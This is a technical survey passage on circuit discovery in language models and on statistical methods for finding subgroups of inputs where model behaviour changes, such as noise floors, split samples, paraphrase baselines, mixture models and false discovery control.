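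Friedman had warned that the average is a useful summary only if a feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and suggested comparing it with a few individual curves. He also argued that the average describes the effect completely if the feature's contribution is either added to that of the other features or multiplied by it. In the multiplied case, however, the average is a safe guide only if the multiplying factor always has the same sign. Apart from the small X₁ term, the rule above multiplies X₂ by −5 or +5, and the curve is flat because this factor averages to zero.

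### Circuits and faithfulness

Language models have no short list of numerical features to vary, so researchers more often look for a circuit inside the model. They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (which process the vector for each token separately). An edge carries the output of one node to a later one. To find a circuit for a task, they calculate an attribution score for each edge on each example, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the highest-scoring edges.

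They then check whether the circuit can do the task alone. They let the circuit's edges carry their normal activations, give all the others activations from a contrasting prompt, and measure m, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the contrasting one. The faithfulness of circuit C is

faithfulness = (m of C − m of the empty circuit) / (m of the full model − m of the empty circuit)

If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3.5 for C, then the faithfulness of C is 4.5/5, or 0.9. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer more than the full model does, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. Faithfulness over a dataset is an average, so a circuit can score 1 by exceeding the full model on some prompts and falling short of it on others.

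### One circuit from two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether high faithfulness shows that a circuit represents a single mechanism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two unrelated tasks: adding numbers, and "entity binding", in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model must name the object in a given box. They looked for one circuit on each task and one on an equal mixture of 600 examples. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

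| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the separate circuits works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither, which suggests that the model uses more than one mechanism. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its faithfulness could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for the whole dataset.

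Here averaging combines mechanisms instead of cancelling them. Many edges, like component D in the earlier table, score high on one task and near zero on the other. Averaging halves their scores, but a halved score can still rank in the top 5%. If an edge matters on only 5% of the examples, averaging would divide its score by 20, and the edge might well fall below that cutoff. Rai and colleagues therefore warn that a circuit may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use.

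The pattern was common but not universal. The researchers used EAP-IG, a method that estimates edge scores from gradients, to test ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks. In all ten, the mixed circuit's faithfulness was at least 0.46 on both tasks. With a cruder gradient method, the pattern appeared in seven of nine cases. One exception was the pair in the table, where the mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The researchers conclude only that mixing can happen without lowering faithfulness.

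#### Variants of the same task

A model may also use several mechanisms on a dataset for a single task. To look for them, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names used. They paired variants that differed in only one respect and tested whether the circuit found on one variant worked about as well on the second variant as the second variant's own circuit did. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

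| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Indirect object identification means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Replacing the names with labels such as "Person X" produced failures in both directions in all three models tested.

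In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first box in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.27 on prompts about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. On prompts about the first box, the last box's circuit had a higher faithfulness than the first box's own. This one-way transfer could mean that the last box's mechanism includes everything needed for the first box, or that the two mechanisms are distinct but overlap.

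The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but not all seven are equally convincing. In one failed transfer, the transferred circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the variant's own circuit. The 5.9-point shortfall barely exceeded the noise floor of 5.3. In another, the figures were 0.96 and 1.08, so the transferred circuit was closer to the full model's behaviour and counted as a failure only because the variant's own circuit overshot.

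The noise floor also covers only the choice of test prompts, not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which matters too. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. This overlap was 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant's data. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so most variants' circuits look almost as similar as two circuits for the same variant. The seven pairs with no transfer had lower overlaps, from 0.30 to 0.48, but a low overlap does not by itself predict failure. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an overlap of 0.36, yet each worked as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did.

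#### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the examples into groups before averaging their scores, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version uses clustering:

1. Calculate the attribution score of every edge on each example. This gives about 30,000 scores per example for GPT-2 Small, the smallest model they used, and about a million for Llama.
2. For each example, keep the edges with the largest absolute scores until they account for 99% of the total. Replace their scores with 1 and all others with 0.
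3. Compress each example's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
4. Group similar examples with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Choose the number of groups with the gap statistic, which compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in structureless data.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

The second step discards the signs, so an edge that scores +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half would get a 1 on all of them and could not help separate the halves. The researchers report similar results without this step, so their datasets may contain few such edges, but the method as described is poorly suited to finding cancellation.

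The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, each cluster contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. For GPT-2, the circuits from these clusters were faithful on their own task, and their faithfulness on the other task was mostly close to zero. When the researchers split the examples randomly into groups of the same sizes instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

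The results within tasks are weaker. The gap statistic produced too many clusters, typically about ten where there were two or three variants, so the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants. For the seven pairs with no transfer, at least 87% of the examples then fell into clusters dominated by one variant. The clusters' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses that need separate validation.

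### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can differ even when the underlying computation does not. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and must predict D. They kept the rule fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them.

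They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three for each model and condition. They used the ACDC algorithm, which removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the model's output. The circuits seemed to specialise by token frequency. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and most of the models had larger circuits for rare tokens.

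The circuits nevertheless worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, although the average overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.37. Much of the structural difference came from the extraction process. In that model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band, but those circuits performed equally well on one another's data. When several routes through the model can do the same job, small differences in the data can determine which one the algorithm keeps.

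The researchers also started with the edges found in all five conditions (the common core), added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that one, which they interpret as evidence that condition-specific edges are useful in every condition. But in every model, the gain on a condition's own inputs equals the whole difference in accuracy between the common core and the full circuit, while the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the transfer of whole circuits is better evidence.

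In another test, the researchers replaced an activation from one band with an activation from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the new activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement worked best in or near the final layers, where the activation may already contain the answer, whichever mechanism produced it.

#### Checking that the test can find a difference

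To check that the procedure would not always find transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy an answer from the prompt, or recall it from a memorised table. They first disabled groups of components to confirm that six of the models used different parts for the two rules. The procedure detected the difference in all six. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule slightly lowered accuracy on the other. The procedure would therefore probably have detected separate mechanisms this distinct in the copying task, though it might miss subtler ones.

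The researchers repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement and again found different circuits that transferred broadly. In only one of the five models, circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on the band they came from.

The averages hide an asymmetry. In the largest model, circuits for rare tokens were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, but circuits for common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare tokens being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common tokens. In the agreement task, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

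Pooling models also created false patterns. Across all five models, the correlation between a circuit's relative size and the share of its edges found in every condition was 0.96. Within individual models, it averaged 0.01. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, although the relationship disappears within models rather than reversing.

### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied how much circuits vary between examples of one task and between tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. They built the task's circuit by taking the components that appeared in at least half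 of the examples' circuits, rather than by averaging scores.

They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they disabled the task's circuit and recorded the fall in accuracy, then subtracted the average fall caused by disabling the other tasks' circuits. They did this first for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then for the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

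| Unit | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components are stable from one example to the next, but disabling the circuit for one task harms performance on another task almost as much as on the first. Trying to remove an unwanted behaviour this way would probably damage many others. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to a task, but they cover very little of what the model uses on any single example.

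The low consistency of neurons does not prove that a task involves many mechanisms, because the neurons may be interchangeable or the scores may be noisy. Voting can also hide mechanisms. If three mechanisms each handled a third of the examples, no component used by only one of them would reach the 50% threshold, however important it was.

The resulting circuit also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani found that component circuits from two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 on the same task, whereas circuits from one of those methods had an overlap of 0.56 across different tasks.

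### Whether the three studies conflict

The studies ask different questions about different changes in the input.

| Study | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | The task, or its wording, complexity or names | Whether one circuit is enough for other inputs |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | How common the tokens are | Whether circuits that look different work on the same inputs |
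| Li and Subramani | The example, or the task | Whether examples share components, and what disabling them damages |

Li and Subramani found that component circuits for different tasks have much in common. This is compatible with the failure of addition and entity-binding circuits to transfer, because a component can be necessary for two tasks without being sufficient for either. Disabling an MLP block that every task needs will damage them all, while keeping only the edges that matter for addition can still leave out what entity binding needs.

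Rai and colleagues also agree with Bayat Makou and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. Both groups regard transfer as better evidence than overlap, and the 43 pairs that transferred both ways are further cases of circuits that differ in structure but work on each other's inputs. Similarly, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but is just as faithful on addition, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges were replaceable. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not claim that every structural difference is an artefact. Changing token frequency is minor compared with moving the queried item or replacing names with labels, and a model could easily use one mechanism across token frequencies but several across the larger changes.

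Most pairs of variants showed partial transfer, and it is still unclear how to interpret this. A difference in circuit size may explain the asymmetry in the copying task, but it cannot explain one-way transfer between variants, because all of those circuits had the same number of edges. Chance differences in which edges the algorithm selected could still explain some of it. Extracting several circuits from each variant, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, would show whether circuits from different variants fail on each other's prompts more often than circuits extracted repeatedly from the same variant do.

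## How to detect hidden subpopulations

Some apparent differences between inputs are due to chance. Evaluators should therefore estimate how large these chance differences are before they search for a property that separates the inputs.

### Sampling noise

Suppose a model answers a prompt safely half of the time, and a change to the model has no effect on this. An evaluator samples 20 answers before the change and 20 after. Each safe rate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/20 = 0.0125, so the difference between the two rates has a variance of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 15.8 points. The difference is roughly normally distributed around zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or 0.798, times its standard deviation:

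0.798 × 15.8 = 12.6 points

The evaluator should therefore expect an apparent effect of about 12.6 points (12.5 by exact binomial calculation) on a prompt with no real effect. At a true safe rate of 90% the figure is 7.6 points, and at 0% or 100% it is zero. Halving the noise requires four times as many answers.

Twenty answers can also miss a failure completely. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all 20 answers will be safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines whether an evaluator can use relationships between prompts to decide which apparently safe prompts to sample again.

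#### Bootstrap noise floors

Noise raises both instability (the average absolute effect) and worst-tail degradation (the average loss in the worst-affected tenth), so Zhang and colleagues estimated a noise floor for each. For each question, they took the 20 answers given without any added text and sampled from them, with replacement, to make fake "before" and "after" sets. Any difference between the two sets was noise, because both came from the same answers. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times, calculated both measures each time, and subtracted each measure's average from its real result.

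The worst tenth needs a large correction because noise affects which prompts fall into it. If every prompt had a safe rate of 50% and none had changed, the worst tenth would still appear to have lost about 28 points, since the lowest tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean.

#### Split samples

Choosing the inputs with one set of answers and measuring the effect with another avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues randomly divided each question's answers into two halves and calculated the effect in each half, d₁ and d₂. They used d₁ to find the worst tenth of questions and averaged d₂ over those questions. They then swapped the halves, repeated this over 200 random divisions, and averaged the results. The noise in d₂ is independent of the noise in d₁, so it doesn't affect which questions are chosen.

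The table shows the loss in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split samples (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 (5.8–18.4) |
| gpt-4.1 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 (14.3–33.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 (13.8–26.5) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 (40.6–62.4) |

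About half of gpt-5.5's apparent loss was noise. The split-sample estimate is higher than the estimate after subtraction in 31 of the 32 model-benchmark pairs, which suggests that subtraction removes too much. Noise adds 12.6 points to the expected absolute effect on an input with no real effect, but almost nothing on an input with a real effect of 50 points, because upward and downward errors cancel there. The split-sample estimate is probably a little low too, because a noisy ranking misses some of the worst inputs.

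Split samples also provide a general test for heterogeneity. The covariance between d₁ and d₂ across inputs estimates the variance of the true effects, because the two halves share nothing else. An evaluator can shuffle d₂ among the inputs many times and check whether the real covariance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The correlation between the halves indicates how much of the variance in each half comes from true effects rather than noise. It was 0.77 for gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, so a list of the questions that most affected DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have mostly reflected noise.

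### A paraphrase baseline for edited prompts

In counterfactual prompting, a researcher changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and treats any change in the model's answer as an effect of that detail. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that this method needs another baseline, because a model's answers also change when the prompt is harmlessly reworded.

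A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters answered 919 medical questions where the patient's gender was not clinically relevant. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). Each paraphrase had to change about the same share of tokens as the gender swap, because larger edits change more answers regardless of their content.

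Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of medical triage with 100 patient descriptions, four kinds of edit, three questions and two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit had a larger effect than sampling noise would explain. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, 12 of the 14 were no longer significant. Repeatedly sampling an unchanged prompt is therefore not a sufficient control for an edited one. Across five measures, only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, all for adding expressive language with the smaller model. The other edits may still have had effects, because 100 descriptions is a small sample and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have made the baseline too high.

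#### Measures that detect small shifts

The choice of measure also affects whether an experiment finds an effect. Yang and colleagues gave biographies of professors and nurses to Qwen3-8B, asked it which profession each person had, and swapped the gendered words.

| Measure | 4,472 biographies | 1,724 biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, beyond paraphrase | +0.6 points (p < 0.001) | +0.3 points (p = 0.093) |
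| Mutual information, beyond paraphrase | −0.045 (p < 0.001) | −0.022 (p = 0.078) |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, beyond paraphrase | +0.004 (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰) | +0.004 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Shift in log-odds of "professor" | −0.52 (p < 10⁻²⁰) | −0.55 (p < 10⁻²⁰) |

Mutual information measures how well the answers before the swap predict those after it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the model's probabilities for the two answers before and after the swap, separately for each biography, and is 0 if they are identical. On the smaller sample it detected the effect clearly, while the first two measures did not. Those two use only the final answer, so a shift too small to change that answer does not affect them. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 between biographies, and a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that averaging does not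 explain the difference between the measures, because the divergence is averaged over biographies too.

The last row would have been close to zero if Yang and colleagues had taken a plain average over all swaps. They used equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, so half of the swaps were from male to female and half were the reverse. According to their regression, a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 and a swap to male raised them by the same amount. They avoided this cancellation by coding the two directions as +1 and −1, which was possible because they knew the original gender. The divergence has no sign, so it cannot cancel, but it does not show the direction of the change. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not make available.

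### Groups named in advance

If an evaluator suspects that particular groups respond differently, the simplest approach is to report the mean effect, its error bar and the number of inputs for each group. A significant effect in one group but not in another is not enough to show that the groups differ. Suppose the effect is +6 points on medical prompts and +3 on legal ones, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the medical effect is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two effects is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, so these results don't show that the change affected the groups differently.

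An interaction test examines this difference directly:

z = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here z is 0.85, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With more groups or several factors, the evaluator can fit a regression with terms for the group, the model version, and the combination of the two (the interaction). *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies such a regression to each questionnaire item, with terms for the model, the language (Chinese or English), and their interaction.

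The same study uses McNemar-type tests to check whether language affects how often models give a valid response. If b pairs of responses are valid only in Chinese and c only in English, McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

McNemar's test statistic is zero whenever b and c, the counts of disagreements in each direction, are equal, even if both are large. The test is popular for comparing two models on the same questions, but it cannot detect this cancellation. Running it separately for each item or group prevents opposite effects in different groups from cancelling.

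Groups can also be broad enough to hide opposite results. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) estimates how scores changed when an instruction to reason step by step was inserted into a prompt. The estimate was +0.027 on GSM8K and −0.162 on MultiArith, although both consist of arithmetic word problems. The unweighted average over eight datasets, including these two, was +0.006. These are associations, not causal effects, but they are a good reason to look at individual datasets before combining them into a group such as "mathematics".

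A mixed-effects model is useful when there are many groups. It treats each group's effect as a draw from a normal distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) fits one to the results of five language models and finds that failures are more common on longer prompts, with an average slope of 0.118. The slopes have a variance of 0.006, which the paper interprets as minimal variation between models. But the standard deviation is 0.077, about two thirds of the average slope. If the slopes were normally distributed, about 6% of models would fail less often on longer prompts. An estimate from five models is too uncertain to show whether such models exist.

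The choice of scale can also create or remove an interaction. If a change lowers the log-odds of a safe answer by the same 0.19 on every prompt, the safe rate still falls by 4.7 percentage points on a prompt that started at 50% and by only 1.0 point on one that started at 95%. Changing the scale cannot turn a loss on an input into a gain, so differences in sign are more robust than differences in size.

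#### How many prompts an interaction test needs

If N prompts are split into two equal groups, and the observed effects have standard deviation σ within each group, each group's mean effect has a standard error of σ/√(N/2). The difference between the two means, which is the interaction, has a standard error of 2σ/√N. That is twice the standard error of the overall mean effect (if the groups' true means are similar), so detecting an interaction takes four times as many prompts as detecting an overall effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the overall effect, it takes 16 times as many.

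Suppose an evaluator wants to detect an effect of +5 points on medical prompts and −5 on legal ones, a difference δ of 0.10. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level,

N = 4σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

With K answers per prompt before and after the change, σ² is the sampling variance, 2p(1 − p)/K, plus the variance of the true effects within a group. If the model is safe about 80% of the time, K is 1, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, then σ² = 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.33 and

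N = 4 × 0.33 × 7.84/0.01 = about 1,035 prompts

Detecting an overall effect of 10 points would require only about 260 prompts. If legal prompts made up a tenth of the test set instead of half, the interaction test would require about 2,875.

Sampling 20 answers per prompt before and 20 after reduces σ² to 0.026, so 82 prompts are enough. But that requires 3,280 answers, compared with 2,070 for 1,035 prompts with one answer before and one after. Comparing known groups therefore takes fewer answers if the evaluator adds prompts instead of sampling each one repeatedly. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when the groups are unknown, because the evaluator then needs reliable estimates of the effect on individual prompts.

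### Features measured on each input

Often an evaluator has no particular groups in mind but can measure features of each input, such as its length, language, topic and difficulty. A causal forest searches these features for combinations that predict the effect. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) describes its use for depression treatments. The forest combines many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the patients into groups, choosing the splits that make the treatment effects differ most between groups. The estimated effect in each final group is the average outcome of the treated patients minus that of the untreated ones.

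An evaluator who has run both versions of a model on every input can measure Δ(x) directly, so an ordinary regression tree that predicts it is enough:

1. Divide the inputs at random into three sets, for building the tree, estimating its effects and checking it.
2. In the first set, try every feature and every cutoff. If a split produces groups of n₁ and n₂ inputs with mean effects m₁ and m₂, its value is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (m₁ − m₂)². Choose the split with the highest value.
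3. Repeat this within each group, and stop before the groups become too small, for example below 50 inputs.
4. Estimate the mean effect in each final group from the second set.
5. Predict the effect for every input in the third set, sort these inputs by prediction, and compare the measured effects of the lowest and highest fifths.

Using separate data for the fourth step is called honesty. Without it, noise that makes the groups look different influences the tree's splits and is then counted as part of the effect. If the lowest fifth in the final step has a clearly negative effect and the highest fifth a clearly positive one, the tree has found real opposite effects.

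The method assumes that the relevant property is among the features or closely related to one of them. A hidden representation from a neural network can supply features that nobody thought to define. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), each student's features included 50 numbers from a network that tracked the student's knowledge.

Predictions of effects can look far too good if the same answers supply both the feature and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.21 between a model's uncertainty and the squared effect of irrelevant text when they used separate answers to measure each, and 0.66 when they used the same answers for both. With so few separate answers, even perfect prediction would have given only about 0.43, so 0.21 probably understates the true correlation. Frick and colleagues had clearer success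 with a prompt-dependent ranking, which predicted users' preferences between models on votes kept out of training.

### No groups or features

#### Mixture models

A mixture model treats the inputs as coming from several populations without labels. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit one to the number of correct answers a model gives in repeated attempts at each question:

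1. Assume that each question has its own success probability θ and that, given θ, the attempts are independent.
2. Assume that θ follows a mixture of H Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1.
3. For H from 1 to 4, find the shapes and weights that make the observed counts most probable.
4. Choose H by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

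The distribution of θ matters when a system has to succeed repeatedly. The chance of 60 successes in a row is 0.2% if every question has a success probability θ of 90%, but it averages 90% if the model always succeeds on 90% of questions and never on the rest. Tironi and colleagues estimated two measures of success over 60 attempts from five attempts per question. On 3,600 science questions, their average error was 1.42 points, compared with 13.65 for a calculation that treated each question's observed success rate as its true one. The improvement was smaller on sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems (6.55 points compared with 14.77).

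The number of components in a mixture model can differ from the number of subpopulations. Tironi and colleagues' criterion led them to select a single component in every fit to the science questions with five attempts, but one Beta distribution can have peaks at both 0 and 1. Even several distinct components may only separate easy inputs from hard ones. Similarly, in test theory, classes found by a mixture model may differ only in ability, while every question works the same way for all of them, according to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026).

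A mixture fitted to scores can also miss opposite effects. Suppose retraining raises the safe rate from 50% to 90% on half of the prompts and lowers it from 90% to 50% on the other half. The distribution of safe rates is the same before and after retraining. To detect the change, an evaluator would have to pair each prompt's counts from before and after retraining and fit the mixture to those pairs.

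Another approach is to map many models and test items together. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) does this for 1,348 language models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Nearby questions on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Two models differed by 14 correct answers, but removing the estimated influence of these answer categories moved one up the ranking and the other down, each by hundreds of places. The answer key defined the subpopulation, as it did for the steering vectors whose effects depended on the answer letter.

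#### Tests for two peaks

If a change helps one group of inputs and harms another, a histogram of the effects may have two peaks. Hartigan's dip test checks for this by finding the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data and measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Simulated samples from a single-peaked distribution, usually a uniform one, show how large a gap is likely by chance. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the test to how well GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 disguise the authorship of different users' texts by rewriting them.

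Noise can merge two peaks into one. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. With 20 answers per condition and safe rates near 50%, sampling gives each observed effect a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so effects of +10 and −10 would form a single peak. Separating them would take more than 50 answers per condition, and more still if the true effects varied within each group. Small samples also limit the observed effects to a few values, such as multiples of 5 points, and the resulting spikes can cause false positives in the test.

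Two peaks do not necessarily mean opposite effects. They could be at 0 and +30, so the values around each peak need to be checked. *Structural Inference* (2025) measured a score called susceptibility for one attention head in a small language model. For the slash character in GitHub files, the score had one positive peak and one negative peak. In a collection of emails, the positive peak came from slashes in web addresses, while the other peak was closer to zero and contained many more slashes.

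#### Slice discovery

A slice is a subset of inputs on which a model does unusually badly, or on which two models differ. Slice discovery tries to find such subsets automatically and describe them in words. Many earlier methods group a single model's errors by their position in an embedding space, where similar inputs are close together. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, instead compare two language models by how well they predict each word of existing text:

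1. Represent each word in context by 768 numbers from a separate language model, and add the probabilities that the two models being compared assign to it.
2. Increase the weight of the two probabilities so that the other numbers do not drown them out.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each of these representations from a small number of 3,000 learned features.
4. For each feature, collect up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. Keep the feature only if the two models' probabilities for these words differ by a set amount.
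5. Ask another language model to describe what the words have in common, then to check its own description. Correct or discard the bad ones by hand.

The method assumes that the separate model's representation captures the relevant differences between contexts, and that the descriptions are accurate.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied the method to about 80 million words. On average, the chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text much worse than the base version (perplexity 13.9 versus 9.9, where lower is better). But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features found, including conversational phrases and some grammatical constructions. The method found the most features when comparing Llama and OLMo models of equal size, whose average perplexities were almost identical.

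They then tested whether the features predicted what the models write. They used features that distinguished Llama 13B from OLMo 13B to make eight predictions about which model would use a particular string, such as a tab or comma, more often. Six of the predictions were confirmed at the 5% level in 500 freely generated texts from each model. This is a better test than inspecting the original slices, because the features came from other text. But it covers only a few hand-picked strings, so it does not show what share of all the features would predict what the models write.

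### False discoveries

A search through many possible groups will find some that look different by chance. If an evaluator tests 41 properties that have no effect, each at the 5% level, about two will appear significant.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which

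p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q/m

where q is the chosen limit. Every finding up to that one counts as a discovery. At a limit of 5%, all six of Tjuatja and Neubig's significant results survive, since the sixth p-value is 0.03 and its threshold is 6 × 0.05/8 = 0.0375. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which requires every p-value to be below 0.05/8, would keep only three. In its basic form, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

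#### Decoys and held-out data

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for checking proposed error patterns. It takes a fixed list of yes/no properties and compares the model's error rate on inputs with and without each one. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes/no labels among the inputs, which shows how large a difference chance can produce. To pass, a property must stand out from the decoys on one half of the data and show a difference of at least 10 points in the same direction on the other half.

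They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about linked tables, designed so that some needed more lookups than others, and on samples from two public benchmarks.

| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Properties confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of any false confirmation if no pattern exists | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
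| Chance of confirming a real 10-point difference | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Difference needed for an 80% chance | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

The procedure found the pattern the researchers built in, a 65% error rate on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the others. Five of the six confirmed properties involved these long chains, so they are not separate discoveries. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks is almost no evidence that none exist. With the LongBench v2 sample, the procedure was more likely to report a false pattern when none existed than to confirm one real difference of 10 points.

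The simpler Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a limit of 10% and the same check on held-out data, confirmed the same six properties and produced fewer false reports (1.4% on LongBench v2). Decoys therefore had no advantage here. The check on held-out data reduced the chance of a false report by more than half for both methods.

#### Patterns proposed by a language model

Evaluators increasingly ask a language model to propose patterns, which makes it easy to generate many plausible but false ones. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for existing methods of this kind. To reduce them, they used half of the query budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. They converted each p-value to an e-value, a measure of evidence that is large when the null hypothesis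 fits badly:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If the evaluator allows for up to M patterns and a false discovery rate of α, the procedure accepts the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which all k of those e-values are at least M/(αk). Unlike the basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the procedure works however the tests are related, which is useful because a language model often proposes overlapping patterns.

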